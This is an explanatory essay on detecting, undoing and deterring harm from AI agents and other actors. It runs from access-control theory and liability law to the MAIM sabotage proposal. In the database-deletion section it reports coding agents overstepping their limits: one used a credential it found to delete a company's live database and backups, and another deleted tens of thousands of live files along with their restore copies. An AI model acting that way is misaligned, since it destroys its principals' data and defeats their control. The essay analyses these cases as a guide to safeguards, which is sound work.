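Knight had plenty of time by Schwartau's rule. The first email came almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and somebody who understood it could have taken the eighth server out of service. Once trading had begun, even stopping the system after five minutes would have cost around $50 million at the average rate of loss, although the losses may not have built up evenly.

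Knight's response made things worse. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures for this kind of incident. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. An alarm therefore needs to reach someone who knows what to shut off, as well as someone with permission to do it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. Such a check could have blocked the orders even if nobody had read the emails.

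On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI said afterwards that it had identified the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 through its efforts to detect abuse, including the "furtherance of violent activities", and had banned it that month. People at the company reviewed the activity and considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that it did not meet the company's threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

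The detection came about eight months before the attack, far earlier than in any of the calculations above. OpenAI responded with a ban, but a ban can only stop somebody from using a product. This one did not fully do even that, since OpenAI later told the Canadian government that the shooter had opened a second account. The company could not visit the shooter or take away a gun. The police had more power to intervene, but OpenAI did not tell them what it knew.

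The timing model is less helpful here because it assumes that a harmful action is already under way. In June 2025 OpenAI had evidence that a user might become violent, which is much weaker than evidence that an agent is copying a database. If the company reported every user who wrote about violence, police would spend much of their time on people who planned nothing. OpenAI has since changed its referral rules and said it would refer the same account under the new ones.

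It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The RCMP said that officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns. They had also seized guns there about two years earlier, and the guns were returned after their lawful owner asked for them.

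## When can damage be undone after it is found?

When a response comes too late to stop a harmful action, someone may still be able to undo the damage. A bank can recall a transfer, and an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup. If repairs like these always worked and cost little, a company could let people and AI agents act freely, then fix whatever went wrong.

### Lampson's case for retroactive security

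In *Retroactive Security*, Butler Lampson (2013) argues that computer security should focus on dealing with breaches after they happen instead of trying to prevent them. Computer security relies on access control (rules about who may read, change or run what), which Lampson calls a failure. He thinks security works differently in the rest of life. In his view, the threat of prison does more than locks to keep burglars out of his house, and finance is safe "mainly because almost any transaction can be undone".

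He gave a version of this talk at a conference of security researchers in 2012. According to Bristol Crypto's *Retroactive Security* (2012), a blog post from the conference, the audience listened with "a fair degree of astonishment".

In *Perspectives on Security* (2015), Lampson blames the failure partly on how people react to access control. It works by refusing requests, which stops people from doing their work. They then relax the rules, usually too much, and nobody notices until there is a disaster. Retroactive security deals only with what has happened, which is much less than everything that could happen.

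Lampson would track down and punish offenders, selectively undo the damage that malware does to data, and require online services to respect people's ownership of their personal data. He would keep access control but make it coarser, to make it more reliable and less intrusive. The most important features would be authentication, which establishes who is acting, and auditing, which records what they did. He accepts that the result would be imperfect.

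The argument holds only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to its source. The victim must then be able to reverse the damage, or the offender must fear punishment, which is a separate question. The victim must also survive the loss until the repair is complete.

A company that has recovered from a hundred small breaches may take survival for granted, but it still doesn't know whether it could recover from a very large one. Lampson (2004) observed in *Computer Security in the Real World* that people judge from experience how little security they can get away with. There had been little damage, so they bought little security, "while we await a catastrophe".

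### Povey's optimistic access control

Dean Povey had already built a system that worked partly this way. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) gives the example of an employee who comes in early to print a project proposal and finds that somebody has changed the printer's settings. The employee knows how to fix them but doesn't have permission to edit the settings file, and can't find the system administrator. Strict access control would make the employee miss the deadline.

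Povey calls an action legitimate if the rules explicitly allow it and dangerous if they explicitly forbid it. An employee's edit to a printer file is "questionable" because it may be reasonable but needs privileges the employee doesn't normally have. Most systems refuse such actions. Povey's optimistic access control allows them on the presumption that they are legitimate, provided somebody can reverse them later. It still blocks dangerous actions.

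The system works as follows:

1. An administrator decides which operations each user may perform in this way, and certifies that each has a compensating operation that can return the data to a valid state.
2. The user enters a password and requests an operation. The system refuses any operation that has no certified way back.
3. The system writes everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the operation to an append-only log.
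4. The administrator reads the log later and decides whether the action was reasonable.
5. If it wasn't, the administrator reverses it, and can also discipline the user or withdraw the privilege.

Povey calls such an operation a partially-formed transaction. He contrasts it with the well-formed transactions of David Clark and David Wilson, whose 1987 model of commercial security lets users change data only in ways that keep it valid. A partially-formed transaction can leave the data in an invalid state, and only the compensating operation guarantees a return to a valid one.

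Povey's prototype, called tudo, did this for files on a version of the Unix operating system. When the employee opens the printer file, tudo saves a copy in a protected area that ordinary users can't reach. At the end of the session it works out what changed, so that an administrator can restore the old version. If the protected area gets too full, tudo aborts the session and undoes its changes, because otherwise a user could avoid being logged by filling the disk.

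Restoring a file doesn't always undo what people did with it. Suppose a user loosens the permissions on the file that stores account details, and the administrator tightens them again the next day. Povey notes that the administrator can't be sure what the user did in the meantime, and the user can plausibly claim that loosening the permissions was an accident. The prototype also didn't cover messages sent over a network, because it was unclear how to compensate for them. This is a serious gap for AI agents, since much of their work is sending emails, making payments and calling other companies' software.

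Povey also assumed that users generally behave well and rarely need to take questionable actions. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection doesn't behave well, and an agent that takes thousands of steps a day could produce more questionable actions than an administrator has time to review.

### Emergency override in hospitals

Povey suggested that health care would suit optimistic access control, because the work is collaborative and urgent. Many hospitals use a version of it. A doctor in the emergency department may need the records of an unconscious patient who is not on their list. The doctor sees a warning that they don't normally have access, enters a reason and can then open the record at once. Somebody reviews the access afterwards. People call this "breaking the glass", after fire alarms behind small glass panes.

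The override allows irreversible harm, since an employee who looks up a neighbour's illness can't unlearn it. But refusing access can also do irreversible harm, because a doctor who can't see that a patient is allergic to a drug might give a fatal dose. Hospitals therefore accept some risk of snooping, which they can discourage through audits and discipline, to avoid such deaths.

An override can be limited to certain rules. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, divide prohibitions into core ones, which prevent disaster, and ancillary ones, which make it harder for an attacker to break the core ones. Their system always enforces the core prohibitions, but it enforces the ancillary ones only past a threshold that depends on factors such as the user's history and trust level. A hospital might let doctors open any record in an emergency but never let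 them erase the audit log. Similarly, a company might let an AI agent read extra files when a task requires it but never let it delete the backups.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found, which happened to give it authority over everything PocketOS kept with its hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database, and a single request deleted it along with its backups, which Crane said took nine seconds.

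Crane spent two days trying to rebuild the data from a three-month-old backup and recent transaction statements, while customers did emergency work by hand. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway had a copy because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes these backups.

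Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo the same kind of deletion if they made it on its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48 hours to those requests. This delay suits deletions well, because a company will usually notice within minutes if its live database disappears.

Other customers had worse luck. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the same kind of request on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Some weeks later, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command inside a database destroyed its contents. The customer pointed to the PocketOS recovery but was told that Railway could not roll back individual commands without a backup,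 and was left trying to reconstruct the data from the database's own files.

A backup is also of little use if the agent can delete it. In September 2026, a developer asked an agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, reports that the agent followed links out of a test folder, deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, and also deleted the stored versions that the developer could have used to restore them. The developer could still have recovered the files from a copy on another company's server that the agent had no permission to change. Undoing an agent's mistakes therefore often depends on a preventive control that protects the backups.

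### Money that comes back and money that doesn't

Povey thought optimistic access control was a poor fit for accounting and finance, because the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits, but Lampson uses finance as his main example of security through undoing. Banks use both prevention and undoing, and whether they can undo a transaction depends heavily on whether the money has left the bank.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Lake (2025) reports in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that two employees missed the error and a third caught it 90 minutes after it was posted. The bank took several hours to reverse it. The mistake was an entry between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, so no money had moved. The bank said its detective controls had found the error and its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from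 leaving.

Citigroup had a harder time recovering its money in 2020, when it meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but wired $900 million. The legal battle lasted two years, even though the bank knew exactly who had the money and could take them to court.

Cryptocurrency thieves are much harder to take to court. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. WUWM's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) quotes the tracing firm TRM as saying that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor.

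The options for recovering the stolen money depended on the type of currency. Some of it was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a steadier asset, such as the dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can block its transfer anywhere in the world. CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* reports that two issuers, Circle and Tether, froze $2.4 billion within an hour of the attack. Binance soon put the total frozen at $3 billion, though US officials later put it at more than $2.7 billion. Roughly another $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which nobody can freeze. The best chance of recovering that part is to catch the thieves when they try to exchange it for ordinary money.

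Even frozen money takes a long time to return. In November, the US Justice Department obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance. CBS News reported this as a recovery in *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*, but a judge would typically still have to decide who has a legitimate claim to the funds. Binance also won a $6.5 billion freezing order in Abu Dhabi, partly because some of its partners would not return anything without a court order.

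By early December, Binance had recovered its first $27.8 million, less than half of 1% of what it lost. Jeong explains in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that this money was in a stablecoin whose issuer can move frozen tokens without the holder's consent. The recovery was possible because the currency had a built-in way to reverse transactions, much as a bank would.

Binance's customers are better off than these figures suggest. Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the exchange set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds and insurance to cover their losses. This repaired the harm to customers by moving the loss to Binance and its insurers, but it did not recover the money from North Korea, which experts believe uses stolen cryptocurrency to help fund its nuclear programme.

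The theft is a good argument for preventive controls on transfers that nobody can reverse, but Binance already had such controls. Jeong reports that the hackers exploited weaknesses in an engineer's laptop and in the exchange's system for approving transactions. If an attacker gets past the approval step, the owner still has to rely on recovery.

### Which harms can people undo?

Lecture notes from the University of Washington list several ways to recover from an attack or a mistake. An administrator can restore an earlier good state, or replay events selectively to work out what the system would have looked like without the bad operation. Compensation is an option when neither is possible. The notes give the examples of cancelling orders after the 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach. Cancelling an order reverses the trade itself,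 while credit monitoring helps victims notice fraud but leaves their data with the thief.

| Harm | What people can undo | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data, with a recent backup the agent can't reach | Nearly all the loss of data | The disruption, and any work since the last backup |
| Deleted data, with no backup | Whatever they can salvage or re-enter | The rest of the data |
| A leaked password | Future use of it, by changing the password | Anything a thief did before the change |
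| Leaked medical records | Very little, though they can compensate the patient | The loss of privacy |
| Copied model weights | Very little, unless they find every copy | The thief's ability to run the model |
| Deaths | Nothing | The deaths |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and try to train away its safeguards. The developer can't disable a stolen copy. A court could order the thief to delete it, but checking that no other copies exist would be extremely difficult. The stolen model will lose value as better ones appear, which limits the commercial loss, but it will remain just as capable of helping someone do harm.

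Some harms also become harder to undo as time passes. A leaked password is a small problem if its owner changes it within a minute. If a thief uses it that night to copy medical records, changing the password the next morning won't restore the patients' privacy.

### When is an approval step worth its cost?

If people can put a rough price on a harm, they can calculate whether to prevent it or repair it. Let *p* be the chance that an action causes a loss, *L* the size of the loss and *r* the share that can be recovered. The expected loss that remains after recovery is:

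*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

An approval step that reliably prevents the loss is worth having if it costs less than this.

Suppose an AI agent makes payments that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and having a person approve a payment costs $0.50. If the company can recover 95% of a loss, the expected loss per payment is $0.10, so approval costs five times what it saves. If the company can recover nothing, the expected loss is $2.00, and approval costs a quarter of what it saves. Approval breaks even when the company can recover 75% of a loss.

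The best policy is often to require approval for only some payments. Suppose the agent makes a million payments a year, and 1% of them go to places where money can never be recovered. Requiring approval for those 10,000 payments costs $5,000 and prevents an expected $20,000 in losses. Requiring it for the other 990,000 would cost $495,000 and prevent an expected $99,000.

These figures hold only if recovery is free and approval is perfect. If each recovery takes $5,000 of staff time, that adds $0.50 to the expected cost of every payment, and approval becomes worthwhile even when 95% of the money comes back. But a tired employee might approve most of the bad payments. If no money can be recovered, a $0.50 approval step pays for itself only if it stops at least a quarter of the losses.

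Estimating *r* from past mistakes is also risky. A company may have recovered 95% of the money it sent to the wrong supplier, because most suppliers give it back. But a thief will choose payments that the company can't recall and move the money on quickly. A faulty agent may also repeat the same error hundreds of times in an afternoon, and a bank that could recall one payment might not recall them all.

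The calculation can mislead when losses are very large. A 1 in 10 billion chance of losing $20 billion has the same expected cost as the payments above. If 95% is recoverable, the expected loss is again $0.10, so a company following the rule would again skip the $0.50 approval. But the remaining 5% is $1 billion, which would bankrupt most companies and leave other people to bear much of the loss. A company that such a loss would bankrupt should pay for the approval step, and so should anyone whose agent could cause deaths, for which *r* is zero.

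## When does the prospect of being caught deter people, firms and states?

The fear of punishment may stop someone from causing harm that can't be undone, such as a death. Lampson counted on this fear to deter burglars. Whether it also restrains a software company, an anonymous fraudster or a government depends on what each has to lose and how likely each thinks that loss is.

### Becker's inequality

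The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. An actor weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty it can expect, and refrains if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose a forger would gain 10 from a fake invoice and the penalty for being caught is 100. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected penalty is 20, so the forger doesn't send the invoice. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty is only 5, so the forger sends it. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance is 10%.

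In this model, a government can make up for a lower chance of capture with a harsher punishment. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected cost as a 20% chance of losing 100, so a government could employ fewer police and raise the fines. To make offenders bear the full cost of the harm they cause, it would set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of capture. If that chance is 20%, the fine for a harm of 20 would be 100.

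Deterrence depends on the forger's own estimate of the chance of being caught. If a company improves its log review and traces 20% of forgeries instead of 5%, but tells nobody, a forger who still expects 5% will send the invoice. The better review might help the police catch the forger, but it won't deter anyone until potential forgers hear about it.

Punishing innocent actors by mistake also weakens deterrence, because actors compare their risk of punishment if they offend with their risk if they don't. If honest suppliers had a 15% chance of the same penalty, honesty would reduce the expected penalty by only 5, and the forgery would be profitable.

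A good record does not guarantee punishment either. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin points out that the chance of punishment is the product of the chances that the police catch the offender, that a prosecutor then brings charges, and that a court then convicts. If these are 50%, 50% and 80%, the offender faces a 20% chance of punishment. A log that identified every forger would raise the first figure to 100%, but the chance of punishment would still be only 40%. If the forger lives in a country that won't prosecute, the chance is zero even with such a log.

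The model also assumes an actor with something to lose, which is reasonable for most forgers but doubtful for AI agents.

### Certainty deters better than severity

Nagin's review of the research concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime far more reliably than the severity of the punishment. People therefore don't seem to follow Becker's formula, in which doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

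Some of the best evidence on the severity of punishment comes from Florida, where offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at 18 and face much harsher penalties. David Lee and Justin McCrary examined individual criminal histories and found only a very small drop in offending at that age, far from statistically significant. In a separate US survey, Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached the age of adult jurisdiction thought their chance of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

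Nagin relies heavily on studies of policing for evidence about the certainty of being caught. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which police roughly doubled their patrols at some crime hot spots but not others. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. A later review covered nine evaluations of such patrols, seven of which found significant reductions. The reviewers found no evidence that much of the crime had moved to nearby areas.

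The punishment must still be unpleasant enough to deter. In a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked well. Long sentences can also have some effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. They were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. But the researchers calculated that the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

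One explanation is that people can lose their job or their friends' respect because of an arrest alone, whatever sentence follows. Another is that criminals often don't know the penalties, as the US National Institute of Justice notes in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). It adds that there is no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment deters more. Nagin says more carefully that the research on policing and perceptions doesn't test what happens after an arrest, so it can't rule out such an effect.

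Nagin's results support delayed review less than they first appear to. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from police who act as "sentinels", putting people off by their presence, rather than from police who catch offenders after a crime. Studies of rapid response to emergency calls found no improvement in catching offenders, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. Better investigations probably don't raise the risk of capture much either.

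A log that somebody reads the next morning is more like an investigation than a patrol. A notice on the payment screen that a reviewer is checking transfers to new accounts is more like a patrol, so Nagin's evidence gives more reason to expect it to deter. But the notice may deter online crime less than the comparison with a patrol suggests. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which had never depended much on whether there was an officer in the street, changed less.

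### Liability after harm, or rules before it?

A court can't send a company to prison, so the law deters companies mostly by making them pay. Liability requires a company to compensate victims after it harms them, while safety regulation requires it to take precautions beforehand, such as installing an approval step. Liability depends on records, since victims need to show who harmed them, and it prevents harm only if the company expects to pay.

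The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that help determine which approach is better:

- how much the company and the authorities each know about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each approach costs to administer.

Suppose an accounting firm runs a payment agent for its clients, and the agent sends €40,000 of a client's money to a fraudster. All four factors favour liability over regulation here. The firm knows its own software better than a regulator does, and it can afford to repay the client. The client will notice the missing money and knows whom to sue. A court has to deal only with payments that go wrong, whereas a regulator would have to inspect every accounting firm.

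If a developer releases a model that helps somebody make a dangerous virus, most considerations favor supervising the developer in advance over holding it liable afterward. The damage could be many times what the developer is worth, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker used. Supervising a handful of large developers also costs less than supervising every accounting firm. But the developer probably understands its model better than any government does, which favors liability.

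Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, with liability as the main control on ordinary accidents and regulation constraining serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he also argued for using both, because regulators know too little to set exactly the right rules, and liability is too weak when some companies will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Rules can require the precautions regulators are sure about, and liability gives companies a reason to take others that only they know they need.

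### The judgment-proof problem

Inability to pay weakens deterrence most where the potential harm is largest. Lawyers call somebody who can't pay a court's award "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, a $100,000 award is no worse than a $30,000 one, since either takes everything they have.

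Shavell's model shows what this does to precautions. Let *x* be the cost of the precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given those precautions, and *L* the harm. Society does best when the total of precautions and expected harm is as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

A company that must pay for any accident it causes, but has assets *A* smaller than *L*, will instead minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*

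It behaves as if the harm could never exceed its own assets. (This version assumes that the company cares only about its average outcome and doesn't mind risk.)

Suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would halve the risk, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year, ten times its cost. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so the safeguard would save it only half a percent of $100 million, or $500,000 a year, and the company doesn't buy it. Doubling the damages a court could award wouldn't change that decision, because the company couldn't pay the original amount.

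The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so taking care removes the risk of paying instead of just reducing it. Suppose the company has $600 million in assets and the courts regard the safeguard as proper care. The safeguard saves the company $3 million a year under strict liability, which is less than the $5 million cost, but $6 million under negligence, so the company buys it. With only $100 million in assets, the company would save $1 million under negligence, which is still too little.

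One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory liability insurance, which many companies with few assets wouldn't buy voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. Compulsory insurance makes people pay for the risk they create, but it encourages care only if insurers can see how careful each customer is and charge accordingly. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no precautions if its insurer can't see them.

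An insurer could check fairly easily whether an AI agent's payments go through an approval step, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had trained a model to behave well in untested situations. Compulsory insurance might therefore work better for companies that use AI agents than for developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out small companies that could pay for the average harm they cause. They can extend liability to a parent company or to anyone else who has money and some control over the risk. They can threaten executives with prison, which frightens people who have no assets to lose. Or they can require the safeguard directly, if regulators know enough to choose the right one.

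### Punishing the act or the harm

The law can also intervene at different times. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who enforces it and when the law intervenes. With drunk driving, a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car works before the act. A fine for driving drunk punishes the act, even if nobody gets hurt. A claim for damages arises only once the driver has caused harm.

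Suppose a careless act causes harm one time in ten. If an enforcer catches every case, a fine of 1,000 for the harm and a fine of 100 for the act both cost the offender 100 on average. *The Scope of Punishment*, by Garoupa and Obidzinski, finds that punishing harm and punishing acts deter equally well in a simple model where offenders don't mind risk, although more people are punished when the penalty is for the act.

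Punishing careless acts and punishing the harm they cause no longer deter equally well when offenders have little money. Somebody with 200 can pay the fine of 100 for the act but not the fine of 1,000 for the harm. Punishing the act can therefore preserve deterrence where the possible harm exceeds the offender's assets. But it requires more monitoring, because victims usually report harm, while a careless act that hurts nobody may go unnoticed.

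### Liability for AI developers and users

Lawmakers have used both approaches for AI. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets people claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

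That directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A company whose agent paid a forged invoice couldn't claim under it, because the company isn't an individual and has lost only money. It would have to rely on its contract with the agent's provider or on other national law.

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill to create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. Courts had already begun to consider such claims under existing law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, including her claims that the chatbot was a defective product.

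An AI agent's behaviour may depend on its developer, the company that deploys it and the user who instructs it, and each may blame the others. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, criticises one proposal for the legal duties of AI agents because it leaves open which person or company would pay for harm. Under a California law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault.

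California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, also penalizes acts that may cause no harm. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. If breaking the framework once saved a developer $10 million, the maximum fine alone would not deter it even if it was certain to be caught, though bad publicity or the loss of customers might.

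AI companies can also punish their users, usually by banning their accounts. A ban deters a business that has built its products on a model and would need months to replace it. It is much less of a deterrent to someone who can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. If a new account costs $20 and a fraudster expects to gain $1,000, even the certainty of a ban won't deter them.

Developers could make bans a stronger deterrent by checking users' identities or reporting serious offences to the police. Either measure would also take some privacy from honest users, and a determined offender could still switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can ban them.

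### Deterring states with sabotage

No court can reliably fine a powerful state, so the threat has to come from other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

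The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. Starting with limited attacks would give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI projects are currently easy targets. These projects need billions of dollars of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most labs have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

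The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear states refrain from attacking because the victim would retaliate. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to make the project fail, which they call deterrence by denial.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why ordinary nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to an AI race. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the strike. A state attacks only if it values success at more than:

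(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

If *π* is 50% and *I* is 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises this threshold from 120 to 1,020. Fear of retaliation therefore makes an attack much less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* drops out because a state can't make a global disaster less likely by waiting. Even an enormous disaster therefore gives it no reason to wait. MAIM is meant to restore such a reason by penalizing only the states that race.

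It is doubtful whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state from trying to build superintelligence, because the state could gain so much from it. Suppose a project costs 10 and the state values superintelligence at 1,000. If sabotage works 95% of the time, the project's expected value is still 50, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time to bring the expected value below the cost.

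In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that it could. He notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the two sides repeatedly sabotaged and slowed each other's projects but never stopped them. He accepts that cautious leaders might avoid a project that would probably fail, even if the average payoff looked good.

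Hendrycks and Khoja also discuss an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would lose from the sabotage. In Becker's terms, it gains very little by obeying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the state continues, because the state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected rivals to keep escalating. But the threat of wider attacks is deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis warns carries a much greater risk of war.

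### Could rivals see a dangerous project in time?

MAIM also requires states to know what their rivals are building. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies who track chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many US officials with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals.

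Spies could also raise a false alarm. Arnold gives the example of US officials who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 100 is dangerous, and a state's spies flag 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. About 85% of the flagged projects would be harmless.

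With those figures, a state that holds back is still far less likely to be attacked than one that races, so deterrence could still work despite the errors. The immediate danger is that sabotage of a harmless project starts a war. If spies couldn't tell the two kinds of project apart at all, holding back wouldn't protect a state from attack, so MAIM would give states no reason to show restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want rival states to let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and they think the threat of sabotage would help persuade those states to agree. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see a project to make a credible threat against it, but under MAIM it needs the threat to get permission to look. Spying might provide enough information to begin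 with, though Arnold points out that it could also help a state steal the technology and speed up its own project.

The other difficulty is having enough time to respond, as it was for the guards at a nuclear site. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously and build better versions of themselves. Abecassis thinks recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving too little time to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

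Even a slow recursion might not give rivals a clear moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", where a state advances in steps each too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A state that waits until research is fully automated may act too late, but if partial automation were enough to justify an attack, it would have reason to attack every leading developer today.

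Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid. States could also clarify their red lines through talks, or choose earlier ones. The comparison is imperfect because everybody would notice if the US grid went down, whereas an AI project could cross a red line inside a data centre without anyone outside knowing.

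Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see, and rivals would have more time to respond. But such limits would also delay useful AI.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

A threat deters only if its target believes it. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than attack an American AI project. thezvi adds that states have rarely attacked to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous weapon, and that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme.

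Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, since a state may hesitate to start a project it expects to fail. Secrecy would also make retaliation less likely. But covert sabotage looks much like an accident, and a state that blames a faulty chip for its failed training run may try again.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government acts as if it expects to be stopped from advancing AI. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government and many senior US officials had rejected calls to slow down. President Trump wrote that week that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into a race.

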